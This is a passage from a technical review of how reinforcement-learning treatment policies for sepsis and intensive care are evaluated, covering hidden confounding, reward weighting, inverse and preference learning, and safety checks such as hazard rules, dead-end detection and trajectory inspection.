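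Recorded measurements can help an analyst judge roughly whether a value of Γ is plausible. The analyst could remove lactate from the data, estimate the clinicians' treatment probabilities again, and see how much each patient's odds of treatment change. If leaving out lactate changes the odds by a factor of 1.8, it would be hard to defend a Γ of 1.2 for everything that doctors see at the bedside but do not record. This comparison cannot set an upper limit on Γ, because the database may not include the most important reason for a decision.

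Reading a sample of charts provides more direct evidence. Suppose reviewers found 100 patients with signs of severe shock in the notes and 100 without, all with the same recorded state, and doctors had treated 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The estimated odds ratio would be 16, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. Even a sample this small would rule out the low values of Γ that make an evaluation look robust. Chart review would still miss anything the doctors noticed but did not write down.

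### Recent use on patient records

Two 2026 studies applied parts of these approaches to data from real patients. Wei and colleagues used bridge functions on sepsis records to recover missing rewards rather than a hidden state. Rhee's stroke study reported the E-value, a sensitivity measure, but it was falsely reassuring about a trivial gain.

Other recent tests still use artificial data. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method using indirect measurements of a hidden confounder earned 65% more reward than a standard method on benchmark problems the team built for the test.

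A corrected estimate from hospital records can differ from the standard one without being more accurate. To compare their accuracy, researchers could choose a question that a randomized trial has already answered, such as whether early vasopressors with restricted fluid improve outcomes in septic shock. They could compute both estimates from records of similar patients, then check which is closer to the trial's result and whether a range based on a plausible Γ contains that result.

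## What can be concluded when the right reward is unknown?

Correcting for hidden severity does not change V − B, the gap between a policy's value under the chosen reward and its real benefit to patients. Reasonable people would weigh survival, organ function and time off the ventilator differently, but they can still agree that one policy is better than another. Whether they do depends on how far apart their rewards are and how the two policies differ.

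### How far a wrong reward can mislead

Let b(s, a) be the real benefit of a step, and suppose the proxy reward r is never wrong by more than e, whatever the state and treatment:

|r(s, a) − b(s, a)| ≤ e

Over H steps, a policy's value under the proxy is then within He of its real benefit. In a comparison, the proxy may overvalue one policy by He and undervalue the other by He, so

error in the difference between two policies ≤ 2He

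With e = 0.05 and H = 18, the limit is 1.8. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the total is at most 18, so a new policy's lead is certain to be real only if it is more than a tenth of that maximum.

The limit is lower when the policies are similar. If at most 20% of patients at each step would be in a different state or get a different treatment under the new policy, the errors for the other 80% cancel and the limit falls to 0.36. Large errors can also be harmless, since a potential-based reward may add several points at a step without changing the order of any two policies.

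These results would be very useful, but nobody knows e. Much of the benefit of a litre of fluid in hour 2 comes after the record ends, in survival, kidney function and the ability to live at home, and charts don't record how much of that benefit is due to one step. The limit e also has to hold for every state and treatment, including treatments that clinicians never gave. If two patients value the same outcome differently, there is no single b to compare the proxy with.

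A trial can show that a proposed e is too small, but it cannot establish that e is small everywhere. Under the earlier safe-range reward for blood pressure, OPTPRESS's high target scored an estimated 3.4 points higher than its low target. If e were 0.05, a lead that large would prove that the high target was better for patients, yet more patients died with it. If the high target was in fact worse and the true gap was 3.4 points, e must be more than 3.4/36, or about 0.09.

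### Splitting the reward into outcomes

It is often more useful to list the outcomes that people care about and leave their weights open. If a reward is a weighted sum of outcomes, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected outcomes:

V(π) = w₁M₁(π) + w₂M₂(π) + w₃M₃(π)

M₁ might be the survival rate, M₂ the share of time with vital signs in a safe range, and M₃ the share of time off treatment. The formula holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An analyst can estimate each outcome once and then try any weights without going back to the records.

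Suppose a new policy changes survival by −0.02, time in the safe range by +0.10 and time off treatment by +0.10. Survival has weight w, and the other two outcomes share the remaining weight equally. The new policy's advantage is

−0.02w + 0.10 × (1 − w)/2 + 0.10 × (1 − w)/2 = 0.10 − 0.12w

| Weight on survival | Advantage of the new policy |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | +0.060 |
| 0.50 | +0.040 |
| 5/6 | 0 |
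| 0.95 | −0.014 |

The new policy is better if the weight w is below 5/6, and existing care is better if w is above 5/6. Two people who would set w at 0.5 and 0.7 disagree about the reward, but both prefer the new policy. The division of the remaining weight doesn't matter here, because the other two outcomes improve by the same amount.

A weight of 5/6 gives survival less priority than it appears to. Each of the other outcomes then has a weight of 1/12, so saving one life counts only as much as keeping ten patients in the safe range for their whole stay. Among 100 patients with three-day stays, the new policy leads to two more deaths but adds 720 hours in the safe range and 720 hours off treatment. Few people would accept that trade, although many might agree to a weight of 0.8 if they saw only the number.

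The estimates of the separate outcomes are uncertain too. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the change in survival runs from −0.06 to +0.02. If the true change is −0.06, the preferred policy changes at w = 0.625, but if it is +0.02, the same policy is preferred at every weight. The single score can hide this uncertainty. With a low weight on survival, the score may have a narrow confidence interval only because the records measure time in the safe range precisely.

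An evaluation should therefore report each outcome separately, with its own uncertainty, and state the range of weights for which the ranking holds. If the new policy is better on every outcome, the ranking holds for all positive weights. Partial agreement on the weights can also be enough to rank the policies. If everyone puts w between 0.9 and 1, the policy in the example is worse for all of them.

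Separate averages can still hide how often outcomes occur together in the same patient. If 80% of patients survive and 80% spend the whole stay in the safe range, the share who do both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If that share matters, the analyst has to add "survived with readings in range" as another outcome. The range of weights also doesn't cover outcomes missing from the list, such as disability a year later.

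### Which preferences make a treatment the best choice?

The example compares two fixed policies, but when researchers learn a policy from the data, the best policy changes with the weights. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) shows how to calculate the best treatment for every set of weights at once. Doctors and patients can then see which preferences would make each treatment the best choice, without having to state weights in advance.

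For the last decision of a stay, the method is simple. A treatment's value is a straight line in the weight δ on the second outcome, and the best treatment is the one with the highest line. The paper illustrates this with four treatments:

| Treatment | Value if only the first outcome counts | Value if only the second counts | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
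| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Treatment 4 scores 0.2 lower than treatment 2 at every weight, so people can reject it without deciding which outcome matters more. For earlier decisions, the method has to pass each value backwards through the regressions as a function of the weight, whereas ordinary fitted Q-iteration passes a single number. The number of linear pieces in these functions can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, although the resulting advice may remain simple.

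Lizotte and colleagues applied this to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trial randomly assigned most patients to one of five drugs, and those who stopped the first drug could move to a second random assignment, so confounding is much less of a concern than in hospital records. The outcomes were symptoms, body mass index and quality of life at the end of a patient's time in the study, each converted to a percentile.

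Among patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, ziprasidone was best when only body weight counted. When only symptoms counted, olanzapine was best for patients with moderate or severe symptoms and risperidone for those with milder ones. Quetiapine was never best. When quality of life was added, the recommendation for a patient with average symptoms usually depended only on how much body weight mattered. People could disagree about how much symptoms and quality of life mattered and still choose the same drug, probably because controlling symptoms also improves daily life.

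Whether a drug can be ruled out depends on which outcomes are included, though. For the first treatment, quetiapine and perphenazine were never best when the analysis included only symptoms and body weight. With quality of life added, no drug was ruled out for all patients. For patients whose first drug had not worked, clozapine was best for most weightings of the outcomes, but it is much more toxic than the alternatives, and the three outcomes don't measure any toxicity other than weight gain.

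The scale of each outcome also matters. When the team multiplied the body-mass score by 50, the same three drugs remained in the same order, but two of them were best only for values of δ very close to zero. An analyst who tried a few evenly spaced weights could have missed risperidone. The analysis also has no confidence intervals, so a drug that is never best in these data may be best in the wider population.

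### Keeping the moderate option

Weighted sums also cannot represent some preferences that a patient might have. Suppose three treatments are scored on symptoms and side effects, with higher scores being better. The first scores 9 and 1, the second 1 and 9, and the third 4.9 and 4.9. With equal weights, the first two treatments average 5 and the third averages 4.9. With any other weights, one of the first two averages more than 5, while the third stays at 4.9. No weights rank the third treatment first, although a patient who wants to avoid both severe symptoms and severe side effects might well choose it.

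Lizotte and Laber (2016) use this example in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* to argue for a more cautious rule, Pareto dominance, which removes a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. This rule keeps the moderate option but would remove a fourth treatment with scores of 4.6 and 4.6. If a difference of 0.3 is not clinically important, a doctor may still want that treatment because of its cost or a patient's allergy. Lizotte and Laber therefore also offer a version that removes a treatment only if the other is better by more than a set threshold on at least one outcome.

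They compared the rules on the first treatment decision for 1,460 CATIE patients, using symptoms and body mass index:

| Rule | Average number of drugs left, out of five | Patient states with at least one drug removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weights | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance | 4.14 | 68% |
| Threshold of 2.5 percentiles, drugs with poor trade-offs also removed | 4.30 | 55% |
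| Same threshold, but safe for any later choice of recommended drug | 2.56 | 100% |

The fixed-weights rule assumes that a patient's priorities stay the same, while the others allow for priorities that change after the patient experiences a drug. When two rules are equally acceptable, Lizotte and Laber prefer the one that leaves more choice. But a rule that removed no drugs would leave the most choice, so the number of drugs left is not evidence of good advice. A rule may keep four of five drugs because symptoms and weight alone are not enough to narrow the choice further.

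This analysis would be far harder for a sepsis policy with 25 treatments at each of 18 steps than for CATIE, which involved two decisions. In hospital records, confounding and poor overlap would also make each outcome estimate less reliable. The approach has had some use in intensive care. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues in which a policy ordered a laboratory test only if testing looked better than not testing on every part of the reward, after an adjustment for the clinician's preferences.

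The trade-off is clearest when the outcomes of untried treatments are known. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) considers the choice of antibiotic when a laboratory has tested whether each drug works against the patient's bacteria. The reward is

r = ω × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is a first-line drug)

Doctors try to save second-line antibiotics for patients who need them. Suppose a first-line drug has an 80% chance of working and a second-line drug has a 95% chance. The second-line drug is better only when ω, the weight given to effective treatment over avoiding second-line drugs, is above 1/1.15, or about 0.87. The paper varies ω to produce a series of policies, and a hospital can choose among them based on how many ineffective first prescriptions it will accept to use fewer second-line drugs.

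Patients may also want different policies. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) estimates each patient's unknown weights from questionnaires or other information about preferences, and accounts for the uncertainty about those weights when recommending treatment. This approach suits chronic illness better than septic shock, since a sedated patient cannot fill in a questionnaire and relatives may not know what the patient would want.

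### Rewards that the records can test

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez start from the limits of the data. They ask which weights lead to a policy that the available records can evaluate. A set of weights is admissible if the policy it produces passes two tests:

- The policy's value is close enough to the value of the clinicians' policy under the same weights. A large departure suggests that the designer forgot something.
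- The lower confidence bound on the policy's value is close enough to the estimate itself.

If a designer's weights are not admissible, an algorithm searches for the nearest ones that are. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the search began with weights of equal size on the amount of virus, the immune-cell count and drug use. It moved the first two from −0.33 and +0.33 to −0.11 and +0.57, close to the true values of −0.1 and +0.5. However, the simulated doctors followed a slightly random version of the best policy for the true reward, so staying close to their behaviour also kept the search close to that reward. Hospital records do not guarantee this link between doctors' behaviour and the true reward.

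The hospital test used 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients came off a ventilator and left hospital alive, with 3,000 for training and the rest for testing. Each hour, the policy decided whether the patient should be on the ventilator. Of the reward's three penalties, the one for duration began after 48 hours, and the one for abnormal readings applied only while the patient was off the ventilator. The team calculated effective sample sizes on stays shortened to about 20 steps:

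| What the starting reward penalized | Effective sample size before adjustment | Effective sample size after adjustment | Adjusted weights (duration, reintubation, abnormal readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only duration | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Only reintubation | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Only abnormal readings | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

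In the first row, the policy optimized only for getting patients off the ventilator differs so much from clinical practice that its evaluation rests on the equivalent of two patients. Adjusting the weights raises this to 13, which is still far too few.

A reward that is easier to evaluate is not necessarily better for patients. Most admissible weights heavily penalise abnormal readings off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it longer. The team says that clinicians already tend to be too cautious about taking patients off ventilation, which lengthens stays, and that the admissible weights may reflect this bias. Two of the adjusted sets contain a negative weight on a penalty, so one slightly rewards long ventilation and the other slightly rewards reintubation. Random noise in the search may explain these small values, but a doctor would not choose them. Designers can best use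 the method to identify which goals need new data or a trial before anyone can evaluate them.

### Inferring the goal from what clinicians do

Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and tries to learn the reward from the clinicians' own choices. It assumes that clinicians are pursuing some goal well, and looks for weights under which no policy does better than theirs:

w₁M₁(clinicians) + w₂M₂(clinicians) + … ≥ w₁M₁(π) + w₂M₂(π) + … for every policy π

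Reward weights of zero make any behaviour optimal, and many other sets of weights may also make the observed behaviour optimal, so the analyst has to add assumptions. A common assumption is that clinicians choose each treatment with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the treatment's value. If doctors give a drug to 80% of similar patients, the inferred advantage of giving the drug over not giving it is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The figure would be the same whether the doctors were right about the drug, mistaken about it, or following an outdated protocol.

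*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* uses clinicians' decisions to infer the weights of a seven-part reward, with the weights adding up to 1. If a hospital rarely removed breathing tubes at night because few staff were on duty, the inferred weights could make early removal look harmful to patients. A policy that maximized this reward would also delay removal.

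Unrecorded information distorts the method's results in another way. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, doctors gave a drug mostly to those with severe shock, a condition the database did not record. Half of all the patients received the drug, so its inferred advantage is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, even though it saves lives.

Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions is also circular, because the method chooses a reward under which the clinicians' policy comes out best or nearly best. An evaluation under that reward can hardly show that a new policy improves on clinicians, even if the new policy would save lives. The inferred weights can still describe current priorities, which doctors may then recognize or reject. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), learning the reward and the policy together also allows errors in one to amplify errors in the other.

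### Testing a policy under rewards it was not trained on

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a policy still looks good when the balance between the parts of its reward changes. The study used 1,118 Dutch intensive-care admissions for COVID-19, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Every hour, the policies set the ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure it maintains between breaths.

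The reward had an intermediate part for improvements in gas exchange and a final part for survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Because the team had too little information about life after discharge, they used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life. They trained models with six balances between the two parts, using factors from 0.25 to 8. They evaluated each promising policy under the five balances it had not been trained on, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation.

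The team derived two policies from each of 69,120 trained models, one unrestricted and one limited to small changes in settings, for a total of 138,240. In the first evaluation, 17,182 policies did well, but only 56% of those (9,635) also did well under the other reward weightings. An evaluation with a single reward would have accepted the remaining 44% too, even though their apparent benefit depended on how the designer had weighted the reward.

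For a fixed policy, the weighted-sum formula makes part of this test redundant. Suppose the reward is the final part plus k times the intermediate part, and a policy improves the final part by 1 but worsens the intermediate part by 0.5. Its advantage over clinicians is 1 − 0.5k, so it looks better when k is below 2 and worse when k is above 2. Because the advantage is linear in k, a policy that is better at 0.25 and at 8 is better everywhere in between, except for irregularities in the estimator. Reporting the two changes, +1 and −0.5, would let readers calculate the exact value of k at which the comparison reverses, and the advantage at any k that nobody had tested.

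The 56% of policies that passed may still be poor, because the test varies only the balance between the reward's two parts, so every version has the same omissions. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a reward based on length of stay can favour premature discharge. Roggeveen and colleagues say that each part must be desirable on its own, but they acknowledge that the best targets for blood oxygen are not well defined. Some trials of higher ventilator pressure have found lower mortality, while others have found higher mortality.

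All six evaluations also reuse the same patients and the same recorded state. The average admission lasted 12.8 days, or about 307 one-hour steps. A policy that matched the clinicians 99% of the time at each step would match only about 15 of the roughly 335 test admissions from start to finish. The team's estimator combines reweighting with a model, so it can use more of the data but depends on the model. With so many policies, some would pass all six evaluations by luck. One model whose policies performed well throughout was biased against a particular combination of high pressure and high oxygen, which the team found only by inspecting the model.

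Zhao argues that sensitivity to the reward should be a primary analysis. If small changes in the reward produce very different policies, then in his view the study has found a problem with its specification and has not identified a best policy. This is sound advice even for a study with a single policy, since the analyst only has to report a few more numbers.

### Learning a reward from preferences

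People often find it easier to say which of two patients did better than to put a number on either. Preference learning uses such comparisons to estimate a total reward R for each stay. A standard model is

P(reviewer prefers stay 1 to stay 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If reviewers prefer the first of two stays nine times out of ten, its reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the method doesn't require the recorded treatment to have been good, because a comparison of two badly managed stays can be just as informative.

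Reviewers may still credit treatment for outcomes that were due to luck, because patients who arrive with mild sepsis usually have better-looking records whatever the doctors did. If most comparisons pair mild cases with severe ones, the learned reward mainly reflects how sick people were on arrival. Comparing patients who started in a similar condition reduces the problem but cannot account for unrecorded differences. *Latent Utility Q-Learning* also objects that each patient experiences only one course of treatment, so comparisons between courses cannot reveal what an individual patient would prefer.

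Some goals do not fit a single weighted sum. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) instead learns an order of priority among rewards. Its method compares two options on the first reward and uses the second only if they are within a threshold of each other on the first. If survival comes first with a threshold of 0.01, the invented policy that lowers survival by 0.02 loses. With a threshold of 0.03, it wins because its other outcomes are better. Reviewers may find a threshold easier to discuss than a weight, but choosing one is just as much a value judgment. The paper tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, with preferences generated from a known reward, so it could check whether the method recovered those preferences. That check is impossible when the true goal is unknown.

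More recently, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws preferences from written accounts of patients' care and treats any reward as an imperfect observation of the underlying goal. These narratives can mention confusion, pain or a family's wishes, which a table of vital signs omits. But clinicians write them for colleagues and administrators, and a clinician who writes that a patient is "improving" may only mean that the blood pressure has risen. A reward learned from many such notes could therefore end up as another safe-range reward.

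Agreement with clinicians on new comparisons would show that a learned reward reproduces their judgment, but not that their judgment is right. A policy's higher estimated value under that reward would be even weaker evidence that their judgment is right. A more demanding check is to use the learned reward to score both groups of a completed trial. If it gave the high-target group in OPTPRESS the better average score, that would be strong evidence against using it to choose blood pressure targets.

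*medR* (2026) designs clinical rewards from potential functions. Adding potentials to the main reward in the correct form leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot fix a main reward that is wrong. If a designer instead uses the potentials as the goal itself, those potentials need the same clinical evidence as any other proxy.

Language models can also propose treatments without supplying the reward. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a model trained to imitate clinicians assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and a separate program picks from the likely ones by estimated long-term value. Considering only likely treatments limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy from ordinary care, but the choice among them still depends on the reward used to estimate their value.

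Zhao warns that fluent language can hide a disagreement about goals. If a model turns a hospital's stated aims into a reward, he wants reviewers to be able to trace each term to the person who asked for it. They could then see, for example, that a weight of 5/6 on survival came from a doctor who was never told that this weight meant two extra deaths per hundred patients.

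## Which safety checks do not depend on an overall value estimate?

Leaving a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 45 mmHg untreated is dangerous under any sensible weighting of survival, organ function and time off treatment. A developer doesn't need to estimate a policy's value to reject it for routinely doing this. Other checks also examine individual recommendations, patients or records, and can rule a policy out or limit where clinicians use it. Most still depend on the recorded state, and some also depend on a proxy reward.

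### Rules for known hazards

The most direct check is to list decisions that clinicians consider dangerous and count how often the policy makes them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. The team, which included several of the system's developers, defined four hazards that cover too little and too much of each drug. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. In the MIMIC-III records, clinicians often made the decisions on the list:

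| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

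Clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. It did significantly better than clinicians on three of the hazards. The difference on the fourth, withholding fluid when both pressures are low, could be due to chance. The test treats every decision as independent, although one patient contributes many similar decisions, so it probably overstates the significance.

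The team then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, where survival scored +100 and death scored −100. The new policy still made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 88% as many as clinicians. Because a penalty only discourages a decision, the developer can block one that is never acceptable or have the program flag it for a doctor's review.

The paper also says that the penalties reduced the policy's performance only slightly, but this claim relies on estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. A value of 99.5 implies almost no deaths, and 0 implies that about half the clinicians' patients died, far more than in the AI Clinician's original data. The counts of hazardous decisions do not depend on these values.

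Rules like these raise false alarms. Clinicians were more likely to leave a low pressure untreated in patients with low lactate and little organ failure, perhaps because those patients seemed otherwise well. Some patients were probably dying and receiving comfort care, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed an unusually high pressure, for example after bleeding around the brain. Cut-offs are also disputed, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that a single blood pressure target does not suit all patients with sepsis. Festor and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison over a range of thresholds. A rule is easiest to defend when its threshold is well outside the disputed range. For example, a MAP below 55 is a concern whether the doctor was aiming for 60 or 65.

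The rules also miss any hazard that nobody listed or recorded. A policy could give the man with the weak heart from the first section a litre of fluid without breaking any of the four rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, a review, warns that when fluid losses go unrecorded, a program may recommend more fluid even though a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Each rule checks only one decision at a time. Choudhary and colleagues point out that sudden changes in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart's rhythm, and that a policy based only on the current state may produce many of them. A further rule could limit how much the dose changes from one step to the next.

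### Treatments that lead to a dead end

Expert rules cover only the dangers that experts already know. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for dangers in the records instead. They define a dead end as a state from which death is certain, whatever treatment follows. Let D(s, a) be the probability that treatment a in state s leads straight to death or to a dead end. Their safety condition is

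if D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(a|s) ≤ 1 − λ

For example, if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a dead end itself, the condition would forbid every treatment, so it can only guide decisions before that point.

To apply the condition, the method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Under the best possible later treatment, the value Q(s, a) is then minus the probability of death, and a policy meets the condition if

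π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

A second model, with a reward of +1 for survival, provides a cross-check. This approach doesn't require anyone to weigh death against other outcomes. Identifying treatments to avoid is also easier than finding the best one, because many recorded deaths after a treatment can count against it even if the records contain no good alternative.

The team trained both models on MIMIC-III sepsis patients and tested them on 2,942 other patients, of whom 282 died. Among the treatments that non-survivors received 24 hours before death, the models marked more than 12% as high-risk, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. They flagged 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

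Some patients survive after reaching a flagged state, however, so it is not strictly a dead end. The models raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death under a middling treatment reached about 25%, because that threshold best separated survivors from non-survivors. A red flag lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of non-survivors (about 92 patients) and 0.5% of survivors (about 13), so roughly one in eight patients with a lasting red flag survived. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to deny patients treatment.

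Whether the marked treatments caused harm is harder to establish. The team lined up 151 patients by the time of their first flag and found that the estimated outlook began to fall four to eight hours before that flag, as doctors sharply increased fluid and vasopressors. They suggest that treatment may have contributed to the decline, but doctors also increase treatment because a patient is getting worse. The team replies that survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores and similar estimates before the flag. That comparison can rule out only differences that the database recorded.

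Decisions to stop treatment cause a similar problem. If doctors usually move patients in a certain state to comfort care, nearly all of those patients die, and the state looks like a dead end even if continued treatment could have saved some. The analysis therefore still depends on the recorded state and on risk estimates for treatments that few patients received. The team had not tested it on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the treatments it marked.

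### The few records behind an estimate

A reviewer can also ask which records an estimate depends on. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, remove one recorded step at a time and measure how much the estimated value moves:

influence of step j = |V̂ without step j − V̂| / |V̂|

A recorded step's influence is how much the value estimate changes when that step is removed, and it can be calculated without refitting the model for every step. If no step has an influence above a chosen limit, such as 5%, the estimate is at least stable. If some do, a clinician judges whether they are typical of how patients respond. If an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, the records cannot support an evaluation, and this can be determined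 without a clinician.

In a cancer simulation where the true value was known, the value estimate had an error of less than 1% on a dataset with no influential steps. The error was 38% on a dataset where an influential sequence ended without similar patients, and 23% on one where the influential steps came from atypical patients.

The team then evaluated a policy for low blood pressure on 346 intensive-care stays with 6,863 steps. Six steps each changed the estimate by more than the 5% limit. In one, which changed it by 29%, the patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) dropped sharply but the patient received no treatment. The patient was alert and had normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so an intensive-care doctor concluded that the drop was either a measurement error or brief and harmless. In another, the patient deteriorated suddenly but treatment came only at the next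 step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected the two records, neither step was influential.

Such a review can show that an estimate is unreliable, but it does not detect a bias shared by many records. In the earlier example with hidden severe shock, removing one death among the 500 treated patients changes their estimated death rate from 33.6% to 33.5%, an influence of 0.4%, so the review would flag no patients even though the estimates rank the treatments in the wrong order. Influence also depends on the estimator, so importance sampling and weighted importance sampling can flag different patients. The reward in the hospital test was a function of MAP, so even a perfectly stable estimate would have been only about blood pressure. Reviewers should also judge each record before they learn whether removing it helps the policy, because otherwise their corrections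 could bias the result.

### Reading whole stays

Reviewers need more context when the fault lies in the model behind a policy rather than in a single record. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared simulated stays with what happened to the same patients. They chose some cases because the policy recommended a much more aggressive treatment that clinicians used at most 1% of the time in that state, and others because the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient had. Unlike Oberst and Sontag's replay, the method requires no assumptions about how the chance factors in a patient's outcome would carry over to another treatment.

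One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, clinicians had greatly reduced or stopped her fluid and vasopressors, but the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor. The clinicians later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after choosing comfort care. In all five of his simulated stays, the model predicted he would be alive at 90 days, and two of those stays ended within four hours.

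These cases led the team to search the whole dataset. Discharging a patient who is still on a vasopressor is unsafe, but it happened in 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% of the recorded ones.

The way the developers prepared the data partly explains this. They cut each record off after 20 steps and added a transition to survival or death, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The model therefore learned that a very sick patient's stay can end at any moment. Developers can fix this problem once someone notices it, but they would probably never have found it from an average value.

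The wider search mattered because two patients chosen for looking strange cannot show how common a fault is. This kind of review also finds only errors that look wrong to a clinician. Ji and colleagues could catch a missing cancer diagnosis because they had the written notes, but they could not use the notes to check facts that nobody had recorded.

### Withholding advice where data are thin

The bypass patient's case also shows how a policy can favor a rare treatment. Clinicians had given the recommended treatment to only six patients in her state, and all six survived. The most common treatment had 148 survivors and 13 deaths, a survival rate of 92%. If the rare treatment had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, because (148/161)⁶ ≈ 0.60.

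This happened often. In the 100 states where clinicians were least likely to follow the policy's advice, the recommended treatment had an average of 6.4 observations, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. Clinicians most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

A policy can instead give no advice unless clinicians have used the recommended treatment often enough in similar patients. If n patients received a treatment and all survived, the highest death rate that remains compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is

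1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for five patients, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. The AI Clinician's minimum count of five therefore rules out very little harm, and even the minimum of 20 that Choudhary and colleagues use in ICU-Sepsis could still allow substantial harm.

What the program does when no treatment reaches the minimum matters as much as where the minimum is set. In the version Ji and colleagues rebuilt, the policy then recommended giving no treatment, which could be fatal for a patient in shock. The program must instead display no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

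When the program abstains, the doctor decides, so the policy being evaluated is a mixture of the program's advice and the doctor's decisions. Evaluators should report how often the program abstains and for which patients. If it withheld advice in the 100 states above, it would abstain on 26% of all recorded steps. In other datasets, it may abstain mostly for the sickest patients. A minimum count also does not protect against hidden severity, since the example with hidden shock would pass any reasonable minimum.

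### Checking subgroups

A policy may be acceptable for most patients but unsuitable for a few. Doctors disagree, for example, about whether sepsis related to pregnancy should be treated differently. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* (2022), Carey, McInerney and colleagues rebuilt a published sepsis policy and compared its recommendations for 74 patients with pregnancy-related sepsis and 370 other patients matched by age and sex. The policy recommended similar vasopressor doses for the two groups, while the doses clinicians had given differed more.

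The preprint treats similar advice for pregnant and other patients as a sign of fairness, on the view that pregnant patients should receive the same treatment unless evidence suggests otherwise. But if the recorded state omits pregnancy, a policy will give similar advice to patients with similar readings, whether or not it suits them. Pregnancy changes the normal range of some measurements, such as white blood cell count, which is normally higher. The team tried ranking the measurements by their importance to the policy, to see whether it relied on such measurements, but the ranking changed too much between training runs to be useful.

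The sample is also small, at 74 patients. With a death rate of about 30%, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 20% to 40%, so even a large difference in outcomes could go unnoticed. Because the 74 were every pregnancy-related case in the data, the policy had probably trained on most of them. Carey and colleagues say they can't draw a strong conclusion from these numbers. When a subgroup is this small, a developer can still count hazardous recommendations within it, or withhold the policy's advice for those patients until there are more records.

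### Testing in simulators

A policy can fail in a simulator without hurting anyone. The test still produces an estimated value, but the simulated patients' true outcomes are known, so a poor score is a reason to distrust the method that produced the policy.

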